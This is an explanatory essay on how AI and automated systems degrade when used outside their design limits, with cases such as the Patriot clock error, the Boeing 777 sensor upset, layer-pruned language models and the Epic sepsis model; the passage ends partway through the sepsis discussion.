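# How AI systems degrade when they are used outside their design limits

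## What a design envelope is and how systems come to be used outside it

The design envelope of an AI system is the range of inputs, surroundings, workload, running time and outside support for which engineers designed and tested it. The term comes from aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads at which an aircraft can safely fly. The builders have evidence about how the system behaves inside the envelope, but they have to extrapolate to predict how it behaves outside, and their predictions may be accurate. Many systems work well outside their stated limits, which is much of the reason the limits are hard to respect.

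A system can leave its envelope along one dimension and stay well inside on the other four. A program that reads chest X-rays may have learned only from adults, so a child's X-ray is outside its range of inputs. A warehouse robot built for dry, level floors is outside its intended surroundings when a leaking roof wets the floor. A translation service that starts to drop requests above a thousand a minute has exceeded its workload limit. An AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) is beyond its tested running time if its developers tried it on hour-long jobs and a customer leaves it running for a week. A driverless taxi may need outside support, such as a person in a control room who can show it a way round a building site. An accuracy figure from a set of test images covers inputs and perhaps part of the surroundings, but not workload, running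 time or outside support.

### How driving standards write the limits down

The best-developed written design envelopes are those for road vehicles. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the envelope an operational design domain, or ODD. This is the set of operating conditions a driving automation system is designed for, including weather and other environmental restrictions, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. An ODD can be very narrow. The standard's examples include a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour, and a truck that carries parts from a seaport along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Only Level 5, full automation, has an ODD without limits. British guidance on writing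 an ODD, summarised in Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, sorts the conditions into environment (weather, light, connectivity), scenery (zones, junctions, road structures) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself).

The boundary of an ODD is less sharp in practice than in its written definition. SAE International describes a Level 3 system, one that drives by itself but needs a person ready to take over, whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its digital map or following the car in front. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the person to take over. A brief lapse in the conditions need not count as an exit from the ODD, and the automated system itself determines when a lapse calls for a fallback, meaning whatever a vehicle does when it cannot continue normally.

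In its standard 21448 for road vehicles, ISO (2022) adds the state of the system itself to the ODD, including vehicle speed, computing capability and sensing capability. On that reading, a car with weakened sensors can be outside its ODD even on a road its designers planned for. The standard mainly addresses harm that occurs without any fault. Every part may work and the software may do exactly what its programmers intended, but the car may still perceive a scene wrongly or meet a road sign that the specification left out. ISO considers this especially relevant to machine learning, and notes that the conditions that trigger such behaviour can build up gradually. When nothing has broken, the system may fail silently, producing wrong output without an error message.

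An ODD is narrower than a design envelope. The conditions that SAE International lists for an ODD mostly describe the road and the circumstances at the time of driving. Maintenance and remote assistance come under a separate heading, fleet operations. Every vehicle in a fleet could therefore stay within its ODD while the fleet as a whole needs more support than the operator's staff can provide.

### Limits that nobody wrote

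A conventional component at least has a written specification to exceed. A learned component's specification is its training examples, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and it is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scanner reading. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between the two correct responses. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this smoothness assumption.

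A learned system has two boundaries, one set by its documentation and one by its training data, and they may not match. The National Academies cite a program for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its documentation might have described its inputs as "photographs of bears and dogs", but it had learned something closer to telling bears in snow from dogs elsewhere. A photograph of a husky in snow would fit the documentation but fall outside what the program had learned to handle. Developers can test for such gaps, but they can't determine the boundary set by the data by inspecting the model. An input can also be out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data) while meeting every condition listed in a well-written operational design domain (ODD), as a new type of vehicle might.

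A general-purpose language model has almost no defined operating envelope. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that assessing such a model's safety is intractable without one, because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She proposes defining an operational design domain (ODD) for each intended use, with categories for the application, the people involved, the ways harm can occur, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake.

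Even when a product is meant to be broad, an average score over hundreds of tasks is weak evidence about the one task that a hospital or a bank has in mind. Khlaaf's proposal seems right on this point, but it ties the envelope to the application, and the firm that has to write it often knows nothing about the training data. Her five categories, which she offers as a baseline for others to extend, also omit running time, the dimension that matters most for agents.

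### How a system gets outside

Sometimes the conditions in which a system is used change while the system stays the same. A difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, and shift that builds up over time is called drift. If x is an input and y is the correct answer, the data have a joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change.

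In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the input, P(y | x), does not. For example, a stop sign covered in snow looks different from the clean signs in the training set, but it is still a stop sign. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. After a recession begins, loan applicants default more often than applicants with the same income and debts did the year before, so a bank's model trained on the earlier data underestimates their risk. Monitoring the inputs can reveal covariate shift, but detecting pure concept drift requires knowing the true outcomes.

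A system can also move to a new place or a new task. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging model trained on patients at a university hospital and then used for military veterans or in a rural area. Learning methods keep overall error low by favouring accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, and cases that were rare in training may be common at the new hospital. Suppose a model errs on 2 per cent of common cases and 30 per cent of rare ones. If the share of rare cases rises from 5 to 40 per cent, the overall error rises from 3.4 to 13.2 per cent, though the model has not changed. The error rises linearly with the share of rare cases, so there is no point at which it suddenly jumps. Moving a system from training in simulation to use in the real world is another such change. Users can also take a driving system outside its ODD, and ISO classes switching it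 on there as misuse, whether or not the car has a component meant to prevent it.

Systems can also end up outside their design envelope by staying in service too long. Parts wear out, suppliers stop making spares, and the people who understood the system leave. The outcome is not always bad. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity flew 72 times, although NASA had planned for five flights.

Growth in scale is the easiest way to leave the design envelope without noticing, because each use looks the same as before. An error with a one-in-a-million chance per use occurs about once a year in a service with 2,700 uses a day, but about once a day in a service with a million. Running more copies of a system also puts more load on whatever they share, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when driverless taxis stopped in the streets.

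### When success moves the limits

A system outside its envelope usually keeps working for a while, which can lead people to conclude that the risk is acceptable. The classic study, sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), reconstructs how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, after a rubber O-ring failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years about damage to the seals. Engineers would diagnose the fault and apply a remedy, such as a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, and the engineers who warned about the cold before Challenger's last flight lacked the data to persuade their managers.

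Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard shifted a little each time and no one noticed how far it had moved since 1977. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, so checking only for compliance would have missed it. Times Higher Education quotes Vaughan as saying that the apparent violations she had set out to study were fully consistent with NASA's own rules.

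A run of successes is limited evidence that a system is safe. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster before Challenger's last launch. If p is the chance of disaster per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − p)^24, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 12 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, those flights therefore rule out only disaster rates above about one in eight. Even this limit applies to the next flight only if it resembles the earlier ones, and Challenger launched on a colder morning than any previous shuttle flight.

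Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, attributed a similar movement to pressure within organisations. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured an organisation's way of working as a point that wanders between three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, more work than staff will bear, and an accident. Management pushes the point away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overwork. Both pushes move it toward an accident, through steps that each make sense to whoever takes them. Where a system has several layers of protection, one can wear away without visible effect because the others still hold. Because competition is constant, Rasmussen called in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* for visible indicators of where the boundaries of safe operation lie.

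Vaughan's account implies that better reading of the evidence might have saved the shuttle, whereas Rasmussen's implies that the drift would continue even among people who read the evidence well, as long as they could not see the boundary. Neither account gives a rate, and both rely on accidents, which are a biased sample because an organisation that stretches its limits without an accident does not attract an inquiry. Some limits are too strict, because engineers tend to set them where their testing stopped, which may be well short of where the system breaks. Engineers can legitimately widen an envelope by adding operating conditions as new tests verify that the system is safe in them, as Fraunhofer IKS describes for automated vehicles. A run of uneventful use is a poor substitute for such tests, since nobody chose the conditions in order to find the breaking point.

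### Degradation, failure and the claim to be tested

A system degrades when it performs worse but still does its job, and it fails when it can no longer do that job. The margin is the distance between the system's present state and failure. A buffer is a reserve, such as spare parts or idle staff, that absorbs losses before users notice them. Where failure begins depends partly on what people decide to require. Under the definition that Khlaaf takes from software engineering standards, a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or can no longer do so "within specified limits". If a hospital requires 90 per cent accuracy, a model that drops from 91 to 89 per cent has failed, even though nothing distinctive happened to the model as it crossed 90.

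Engineers call a system brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions are only slightly outside the envelope. They say it degrades gracefully if the drop is roughly in proportion to how far outside the conditions are. The National Academies give the example of a brittle robot whose rate of successful grasps drops drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper. The car that coped with a short stretch of faded lane lines degraded gracefully.

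Brittleness describes how sharply performance falls with distance outside the design envelope, whereas "gradual" and "sudden" describe how performance changes over time. Let d(t) be how far outside its envelope a system is at time t, and f(d) its performance at that distance. Performance then changes at the rate f′(d) · d′(t), which is the slope of the performance curve multiplied by the rate at which the distance changes. A brittle system in slowly changing surroundings can therefore perform well for years and then collapse within a week, while the performance of one that degrades gracefully can drop overnight if somebody moves it to another hospital.

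The claim to be tested is that AI systems used outside their design limits decline gradually and then suddenly. The phrase comes from Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* (1926), where a character uses it to describe how he went bankrupt. For the claim to hold, the same system must decline slightly over a long period and then much faster, without a new external shock that explains the change. A log that records only "working" and "not working" cannot confirm this, because every failure in it appears sudden.

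## Why a slow decline can end in an abrupt failure

For a slow decline to end abruptly, a steadily changing cause must have an effect that changes unevenly. This can happen when an error grows until it crosses a limit, when redundant parts hide losses until no spares are left, or when the stable state a system keeps returning to disappears. None of these requires an outside shock at the end, and all of them can occur in systems other than AI. Some of the best-documented cases come from older automated systems, where investigators could trace each step.

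### An error that crosses a threshold

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, a ground unit with a radar, a control computer and interceptor missiles, was there to stop such attacks, but it never fired at the Scud. Programmers had written the Patriot's rules by hand, so it was an automated system but not a learned one. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the computer ran.

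The battery was operating outside its design limits in two ways. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that the designers meant the Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and expected it to operate for only a few hours at one location. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles an hour. This battery had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

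When the radar detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed radar returns only from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. Finding the object inside the gate confirmed that it was a Scud. If the gate was badly placed and a real missile was outside it, the computer ignored the missile.

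The gate drifted because the computer's clock calculation was slightly wrong. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. The number 0.1 has no finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. The computer therefore used a value that was too small by about one part in a million. The computed time lagged behind the true time by 0.0034 seconds after an hour and by about 0.34 seconds after 100 hours.

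The computer scientist Robert Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that this lag should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times carry nearly the same lag, it cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. But when programmers modified the software to cope with fast missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they inserted it in only some of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole lag in the result. The upgrade therefore made the Patriot's accuracy depend on how long it had been running.

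GAO calculated how the error and the shift of the gate grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in computed time (seconds) | Approximate shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot's clock error grew by the same amount every hour, but tracking failed abruptly once the error was large enough to put the target outside the gate. After 8 hours the gate had shifted by 20 per cent, and Patriot officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the shift is proportional to time, it would reach that limit after about 20 hours. By 100 hours it was about 250 per cent.

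By these figures, the battery had been unable to track a Scud for about 80 hours when the missile arrived. The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* lists two Scuds that came towards Dhahran during that time, on 23 February. One was on a path that threatened nothing and the other broke up in flight, so neither gave the crew an obvious reason to suspect the radar.

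If an error grows at a steady rate, anyone who knows the rate and the limit can predict when the system will fail. Here the error grew by about 6.9 metres per hour and the limit was 137 metres, so the system would fail after about 20 hours. The Army had the information it needed to calculate this. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had declined to do so because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for 8 hours or more at a time, and they did not calculate when the shift would make the system useless.

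Army officials released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the radar's range gate, but did not say how many hours were too many. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the computer every few hours would have prevented the problem, because each restart set the clock back to zero and took only 60 to 90 seconds.

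The Patriot fits the pattern of gradual decline followed by sudden failure fairly well. GAO notes that tracking works best when the target is at the centre of the gate, so performance presumably declined slightly during the first 20 hours, but it gives no figures for the loss. The 20-hour figure is extrapolated from the Israeli data, although calculating the clock error directly gives the same linear increase. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so an accurate clock might not have saved the soldiers.

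### Redundancy that hides losses

According to the Department of Defense, two Patriot batteries were in range of the Scud. The second might have defended Dhahran when the first failed to track the missile, but it was out of operation. Engineers add redundant units so that a single failure does no harm, and this works well as long as somebody notices when a unit is lost.

Suppose a system has three independent channels, any one of which can do the whole job, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing during a mission. The system fails only if all three channels fail, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If one channel has already failed at the start, the chance is 1 per cent, and if two have failed, it is 10 per cent. The system performs equally well in all three cases, so its users see no difference as the risk grows a hundredfold.

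Hidden losses are also far more common than visible failures. The chance that at least one of the three channels fails during a mission is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. If nobody repairs anything between missions, the chance that all three have failed after n missions is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)³, which is 0.1 per cent after one mission, 7 per cent after five and 28 per cent after ten. If technicians restore every channel before each mission, the chance of a total failure in ten missions is only about 1 per cent, even though the channels themselves are no more reliable. The last loss need not be worse than the earlier ones, but an investigator who looks only at the final day may mistake it for a freak event.

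These figures depend on the channels failing independently. Three copies of the same trained model will tend to misread the same image, so they offer little more protection against such errors than one copy does.

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 left Perth for Kuala Lumpur with a sensor unit that had been losing its backup components for four years. The unit supplied speed and acceleration data to the flight computer and autopilot, and it had six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors so that it could tolerate faults. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) lists an accelerometer that failed in June 2001, a processor that failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope that failed in May 2005. None of these faults produced a message to the pilots. The first left a maintenance message in the on-board computer, but the rules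 did not require anyone to act on it, and Boeing let airlines decide on economic grounds whether to replace the unit.

Then a second accelerometer failed. About one second later, the crew received warnings that the aircraft was nearing both its upper and lower speed limits. The aircraft pitched up and climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet, while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and returned safely to Perth.

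But the reserve had not run out, because four accelerometers were still working. The immediate cause was a software error. After a restart, the unit did not check its record of the accelerometer that had failed in 2001, so when a second one failed, the software started using the first one's false readings again. The manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and there were no reports of false output from any of them. The hidden loss was therefore necessary for the accident but not sufficient. A separate comparison in the flight computer made the first pitching movement less severe. Engineers had concluded during development that this protection was no longer needed, but Boeing had kept it.

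Hiding faults can also leave people unprepared for when the system can no longer hide them. Boeing gave crews of its other aircraft a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but not 777 crews, because that aircraft's redundant design was supposed to prevent the problem. In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Johnson and Holloway support redundancy but warn that it can hide a "gradual erosion" of safety mechanisms from crews and maintenance staff.

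A neural network can have a similar reserve, because it often has many more connections than its task requires. Pesce, He and Caldarelli tested this in small image classifiers in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (February 2026). They removed the weakest connections in 5,000 equal steps, retraining the network after each step, and could remove up to 98 per cent with little loss of accuracy. A four-layer network that read handwritten digits collapsed only when less than 1 per cent of its connections remained. On a harder set of handwritten Japanese characters, the same network began to decline earlier and more smoothly, then collapsed when about 1.2 per cent remained.

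This is direct evidence that a learned system can lose nearly all its connections with almost no visible effect and then fail abruptly. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers removed the least important connections first and retrained the network between removals. Without retraining, performance fell quickly. Damage to a network in use would not come in that order, and there would be no retraining in between. Pesce and colleagues also interpret the collapse as a phase transition, like those physicists study in magnets. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than for the collapse itself, because random fluctuations prevented them from reliably estimating the transition's mathematical form for the four-layer network on the Japanese characters.

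### A stable state that disappears

Many systems recover from small disturbances. A marble in a shallow dish, for example, rolls back to the lowest point after a nudge. If someone tilts the dish in small, equal steps, the hollow that holds the marble becomes shallower until it is gone, and the marble rolls off the edge.

The simplest equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = r + x²

where x is the state of the system, with higher values meaning worse, and r is the stress on it. Mathematicians call the change at r = 0 a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. The x² term represents trouble that feeds on itself once x is above zero, as in an overloaded queue where customers who get no answer send their requests again. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) describes the fold as the basic way in which stable states appear and disappear, and its form stays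 the same if the sign of x or r is reversed.

When r is negative, x can stay constant at two values, −√(−r) and +√(−r). The lower value is stable and the upper one is unstable. If x starts below the upper value, it moves to the lower one, and if it starts above the upper value, it rises without limit. As r increases, the two values approach each other and meet when r reaches zero. When r is positive, there is no value at which x can stay constant.

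The equation's slope at the stable state determines how fast the system recovers. Small disturbances there shrink at the rate 2√(−r), which is 2 when r = −1 and 0.2 when r = −0.01. Recovery takes ten times as long in the second case, so engineers can use slowing recovery as a warning sign. The distance between the stable and unstable states is also 2√(−r). At r = −1, it takes a push of just over 2 to move the system past the unstable state and into failure, but at r = −0.01 a push of just over 0.2 is enough. The margin has shrunk by nine tenths, even though the system still recovers from every small disturbance.

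The stable state moves slowly at first. As r rises from −1 to −0.25, x moves from −1 to −0.5, and the last 0.25 of the rise moves x by another 0.5. Once r passes zero, there is no stable state and x eventually escapes. At r = 0.01, the whole passage takes about π/√r, or 31 units of time, and x spends most of that time close to zero, where it hardly changes. A system can therefore look steady for a while after its stable state has gone. If r keeps rising slowly, the jump comes a little after the fold, and *Tipping points near a delayed saddle node bifurcation with periodic forcing* (2014) finds that the delay in r is smaller when r rises more slowly.

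Once x has started to escape, reversing the last small increase in stress may not bring it back. Suppose r has reached 0.01 and x has climbed to 0.5 before an operator lowers r to −0.01. This restores a stable state at −0.1, but x is already above the unstable state at 0.1. Since dx/dt is −0.01 + 0.25, or 0.24, x continues to rise. To make x fall, the operator would have to lower r below −0.25. If the operator had acted when x was 0.05, lowering r to −0.01 would have been enough. The Patriot was different because a restart removed the whole error, however long the computer had been running.

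A system can also tip without reaching the fold if conditions change too quickly. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) analyses a version of the equation in which the stable state moves at a steady speed. At low speeds, the system follows slightly behind the stable state. Above a critical speed, it falls too far behind and tips, even though a stable state would exist wherever the movement stopped. An engineer who tested the system at each fixed setting would therefore find nothing wrong.

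The fold applies only to systems whose present state affects their next one. An image classifier with fixed weights processes each picture independently, so it cannot tip in this sense, however badly it performs on unfamiliar pictures. A robot that corrects its own movements and a language-model agent that works from its own earlier notes both have the necessary feedback loop. A feedback loop alone does not prove that a fold exists. Nor does a sudden collapse, which can also happen when a system crosses a threshold or exhausts a reserve. Better evidence would be a system that keeps failing after its operators have restored the conditions in which it used to work.

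### Smooth decline in a part, abrupt failure in the whole

A system may fail abruptly even when the component it depends on declines smoothly. Suppose a driverless car needs 90 metres to stop from a given speed, and its camera can detect an obstacle at 150 metres. As the lens clouds over, the detection range falls by 5 metres a month. After a year, the car can no longer stop in time from that speed. Tests of the camera would show a steady decline from the first month, but the car's collision record would not reveal the problem until the first crash.

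The choice of measurement can make a similar difference with a language model. In experiments described in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), researchers removed whole layers from seven models, briefly retrained what was left, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question. As the researchers removed more layers, scores stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 20 per cent of the layers in the Qwen models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B and 45 to 55 per cent in the Llama 2 models. But the retrained models' error in predicting the next word rose slowly and in a straight line, with no jump where the test scores collapsed.

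Part of the reason may be that a multiple-choice test records only which option the model gives the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer falls from 70 to 30 per cent while each of the other three rises from 10 to about 23 per cent, the model still answers correctly. If it falls to 24 per cent and the others rise to about 25, the model answers incorrectly. This explains why the result on one question changes abruptly, but not why the whole score falls sharply, which requires many questions to fail after about the same amount of damage. The experiments do not show why retraining removed the jump in prediction error but not the sharp fall in test scores.

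Llama 2 70B's scores on school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, by contrast, began to fall as soon as the researchers removed any layers. A developer who checked only the MMLU score would have concluded that the model could safely lose a large share of its layers.

Abrupt failures can also produce a gradual decline when added together. If the lenses on a fleet of a thousand cars clouded at different rates, the cars would reach their limits in different months. The fleet's collision count would rise gradually, even though each car went from stopping in time to not stopping in time within a month.

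## How a model's accuracy falls as its data change

As the data change, a classifier's answer to any one input switches from right to wrong at a definite point. Accuracy is the share of inputs whose answers have not yet switched, so the way it falls depends on how far the inputs were from switching to begin with.

Suppose each picture has a safety margin, the evidence for the right answer minus the evidence against it, and a classifier answers wrongly whenever the margin is below zero. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with a mean 3 standard deviations above zero. If a change in the data reduces every margin by s standard deviations, accuracy becomes Φ(3 − s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

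| Shift (standard deviations) | Accuracy (per cent) | Points lost in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | – |
| 1 | 97.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 14 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 34 |

If the shift grows at a steady pace, this classifier's accuracy falls slightly and then steeply, even without a feedback loop or a late shock. Few pictures had margins near zero at the start and most had margins near 3, so most of the labels switch as the shift approaches 3. If the margins were spread evenly between 0 and 6, accuracy would fall at a constant rate.

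The first step lowers accuracy from 99.87 to 97.7 per cent, but it multiplies the error rate by 17, from 0.13 to 2.3 per cent. The third step only triples the error rate. Someone who tracks errors will therefore notice the change much earlier than someone who tracks accuracy.

### What theory can bound

Nobody knows the margins of a real model on data it has not met yet. The best-known theoretical result, from *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), limits the damage without them:

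error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

The term d measures the difference between the two sets of data. Two classifiers of the same type may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and d is twice the largest such gap in disagreement rates for any pair. It can be estimated without knowing the correct answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type could achieve on both sets. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in the old and new data, because no single rule can then fit both.

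If the old error is 0.1 per cent, ½d is 30 per cent and λ is 1 per cent, the new error is at most 31.1 per cent, but it could also stay at 0.1 per cent. A change in something the classifier ignores, such as the background of a picture, can increase d without causing any extra errors. For large neural networks, which can fit almost any pattern, some pair of them will usually disagree far more on the new data than on the old, so the bound can exceed 100 per cent. Measuring λ also requires correct answers for the new data. The bound therefore does not predict when a model's accuracy will fall, or whether it will fall gradually or abruptly.

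Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, add a lower limit on a model's loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes. They assume a perfectly trained model that meets a growing share of unfamiliar data, and prove that its loss lies between two functions of that share, neither of which ever decreases. A flat function also satisfies this condition, so the theorem is compatible with a steep decline in performance, a slow one or none, and experiments are needed to show how performance changes.

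### Ageing models and distorted pictures

The most direct test of how models age is by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets from four fields:

- temperature and humidity in Basel (2 datasets)
- delays to patients' examinations at outpatient facilities (4)
- departure delays at US airports (15)
- closing prices of large American companies' shares (11)

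The researchers trained four types of model on each dataset: ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs; a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees; gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors; and a small neural network.

The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments to measure how the models aged. In each one, they trained a model on the year of data before a randomly chosen date and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They divided the model's mean squared error at the later date by its error at the time of training. The models were good at the start, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in what they predicted. If the variance stayed the same, a model that began at 80 per cent would explain only 60 per cent after its error doubled.

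Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. But they give no threshold for counting a combination as degraded and do not count how many declined abruptly, so the figure is weak evidence about failure. It also covers only small models that forecast a number, not image classifiers or language models.

The error followed different patterns within the 91 per cent. In some combinations it grew linearly or more slowly, and occasionally shrank for a while. In others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply; one neural network was accurate for about a year before this happened. In a third group, the typical error stayed reasonable but the gap between better and worse results widened, so any single prediction became less and less reliable. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, even for flight and hospital delays that showed no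 obvious yearly cycle. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had stronger seasonal swings in error and higher peaks than the same network trained on a full year.

A ridge regression stayed accurate throughout when trained and tested on the same data as the neural network that broke down after a year. Vela and colleagues attribute the difference to the stability of the models. They add that the settings, the amount of training data and the random numbers used in training can change how a model degrades over time, but they leave the mechanism to later work. One plausible reason is that models with similar predictions on the training data can make different predictions outside it. Ridge regression extends a straight line, whereas a neural network's predictions can curve in ways that the training data never tested.

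The researchers also argue that no particular change in the data explains the abrupt breaks. Their design supports this only in part. Training ended on many different dates, so a single event would affect some models soon after training and others long after. But older models were also tested on later data, on average. If the relation between the inputs and the outcome changed once, late in the data, the median error would stay low up to the age at which more than half the models were tested on data from after the change, and then it would jump. The researchers chose datasets in which the predicted quantity never changed abruptly, but how it depended on the inputs could still have changed abruptly.

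In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Andrew Lohn (2020) used a different kind of test and reached a much less alarming conclusion, that accuracy falls only gradually as pictures become less like the training data. He took 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and distorted them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and black squares covering part of the scene. He applied each distortion at ten strengths and ran five existing image classifiers on the results without retraining them.

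Lohn's curves do not all have the same shape, however. Under one kind of blur, accuracy fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Under other distortions it fell more suddenly, and when he brightened or darkened the pictures, the shape of the curve depended on the network. In one test, accuracy appeared to fall slowly and then faster because of the choice of scale. Lohn increased the side of a black square in equal steps, but the hidden area grows with the square of the side. When he hid about the same total area with many small squares, accuracy fell almost linearly at first, and it fell further than with the single square.

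Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got about 3 per cent of words wrong on clearly read newspaper text, where people got 5 per cent wrong. On recordings with real background noise, it got 22 per cent wrong, compared with 12 per cent for people. Its accuracy fell faster than theirs but did not collapse. Lohn notes that the training data may have included similar noise, which makes this a weak test of unfamiliar conditions.

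The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lohn measured performance against distance from the training data, whereas Vela and colleagues measured it against time, so his smooth curves are compatible with their abrupt breaks. Lohn's measure, accuracy over 1,000 pictures, falls by only 0.1 percentage points for each additional picture the model gets wrong. Vela and colleagues used squared error, which has no upper limit. A forecast that is wrong by ten times as much adds a hundred times as much to the total, so a few very bad forecasts can make it rise sharply. The experiments show that performance can decline smoothly or abruptly, but neither study provides a usable estimate of how often each happens.

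### Equal in testing, unequal in use

The ridge regression and the neural network both looked good when they were new. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently in use. Even two copies of one network can behave differently when only the random numbers at the start of training differ.

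The program that relied on snow to recognise bears shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a collection of winter photographs, an animal's shape identifies it correctly 98 per cent of the time, and so does the presence of snow. A classifier that uses shape and one that uses snow would both score 98 per cent on winter test photographs, and testing them on more winter photographs would not reveal the difference between them. In summer photographs, shape still works 98 per cent of the time but snow is no better than a coin toss, so the snow classifier's accuracy drops to 50 per cent while the shape classifier's stays the same.

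This also explains why the Ben-David bound is so loose. If the two classifiers are of the same type and have the same error on the old data, the bound sets the same limit on their error on the new data, and that limit must be high enough to cover the classifier that uses snow. To tell them apart before use, a developer has to test them on photographs in which shape and snow disagree, and so must already suspect that a classifier might be using snow.

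### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have faced a similar problem with a program that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and can kill quickly. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the program calculates a score from a patient's records and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

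Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 per cent. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

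At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It still raised alerts for 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total. Only about 12 per cent of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

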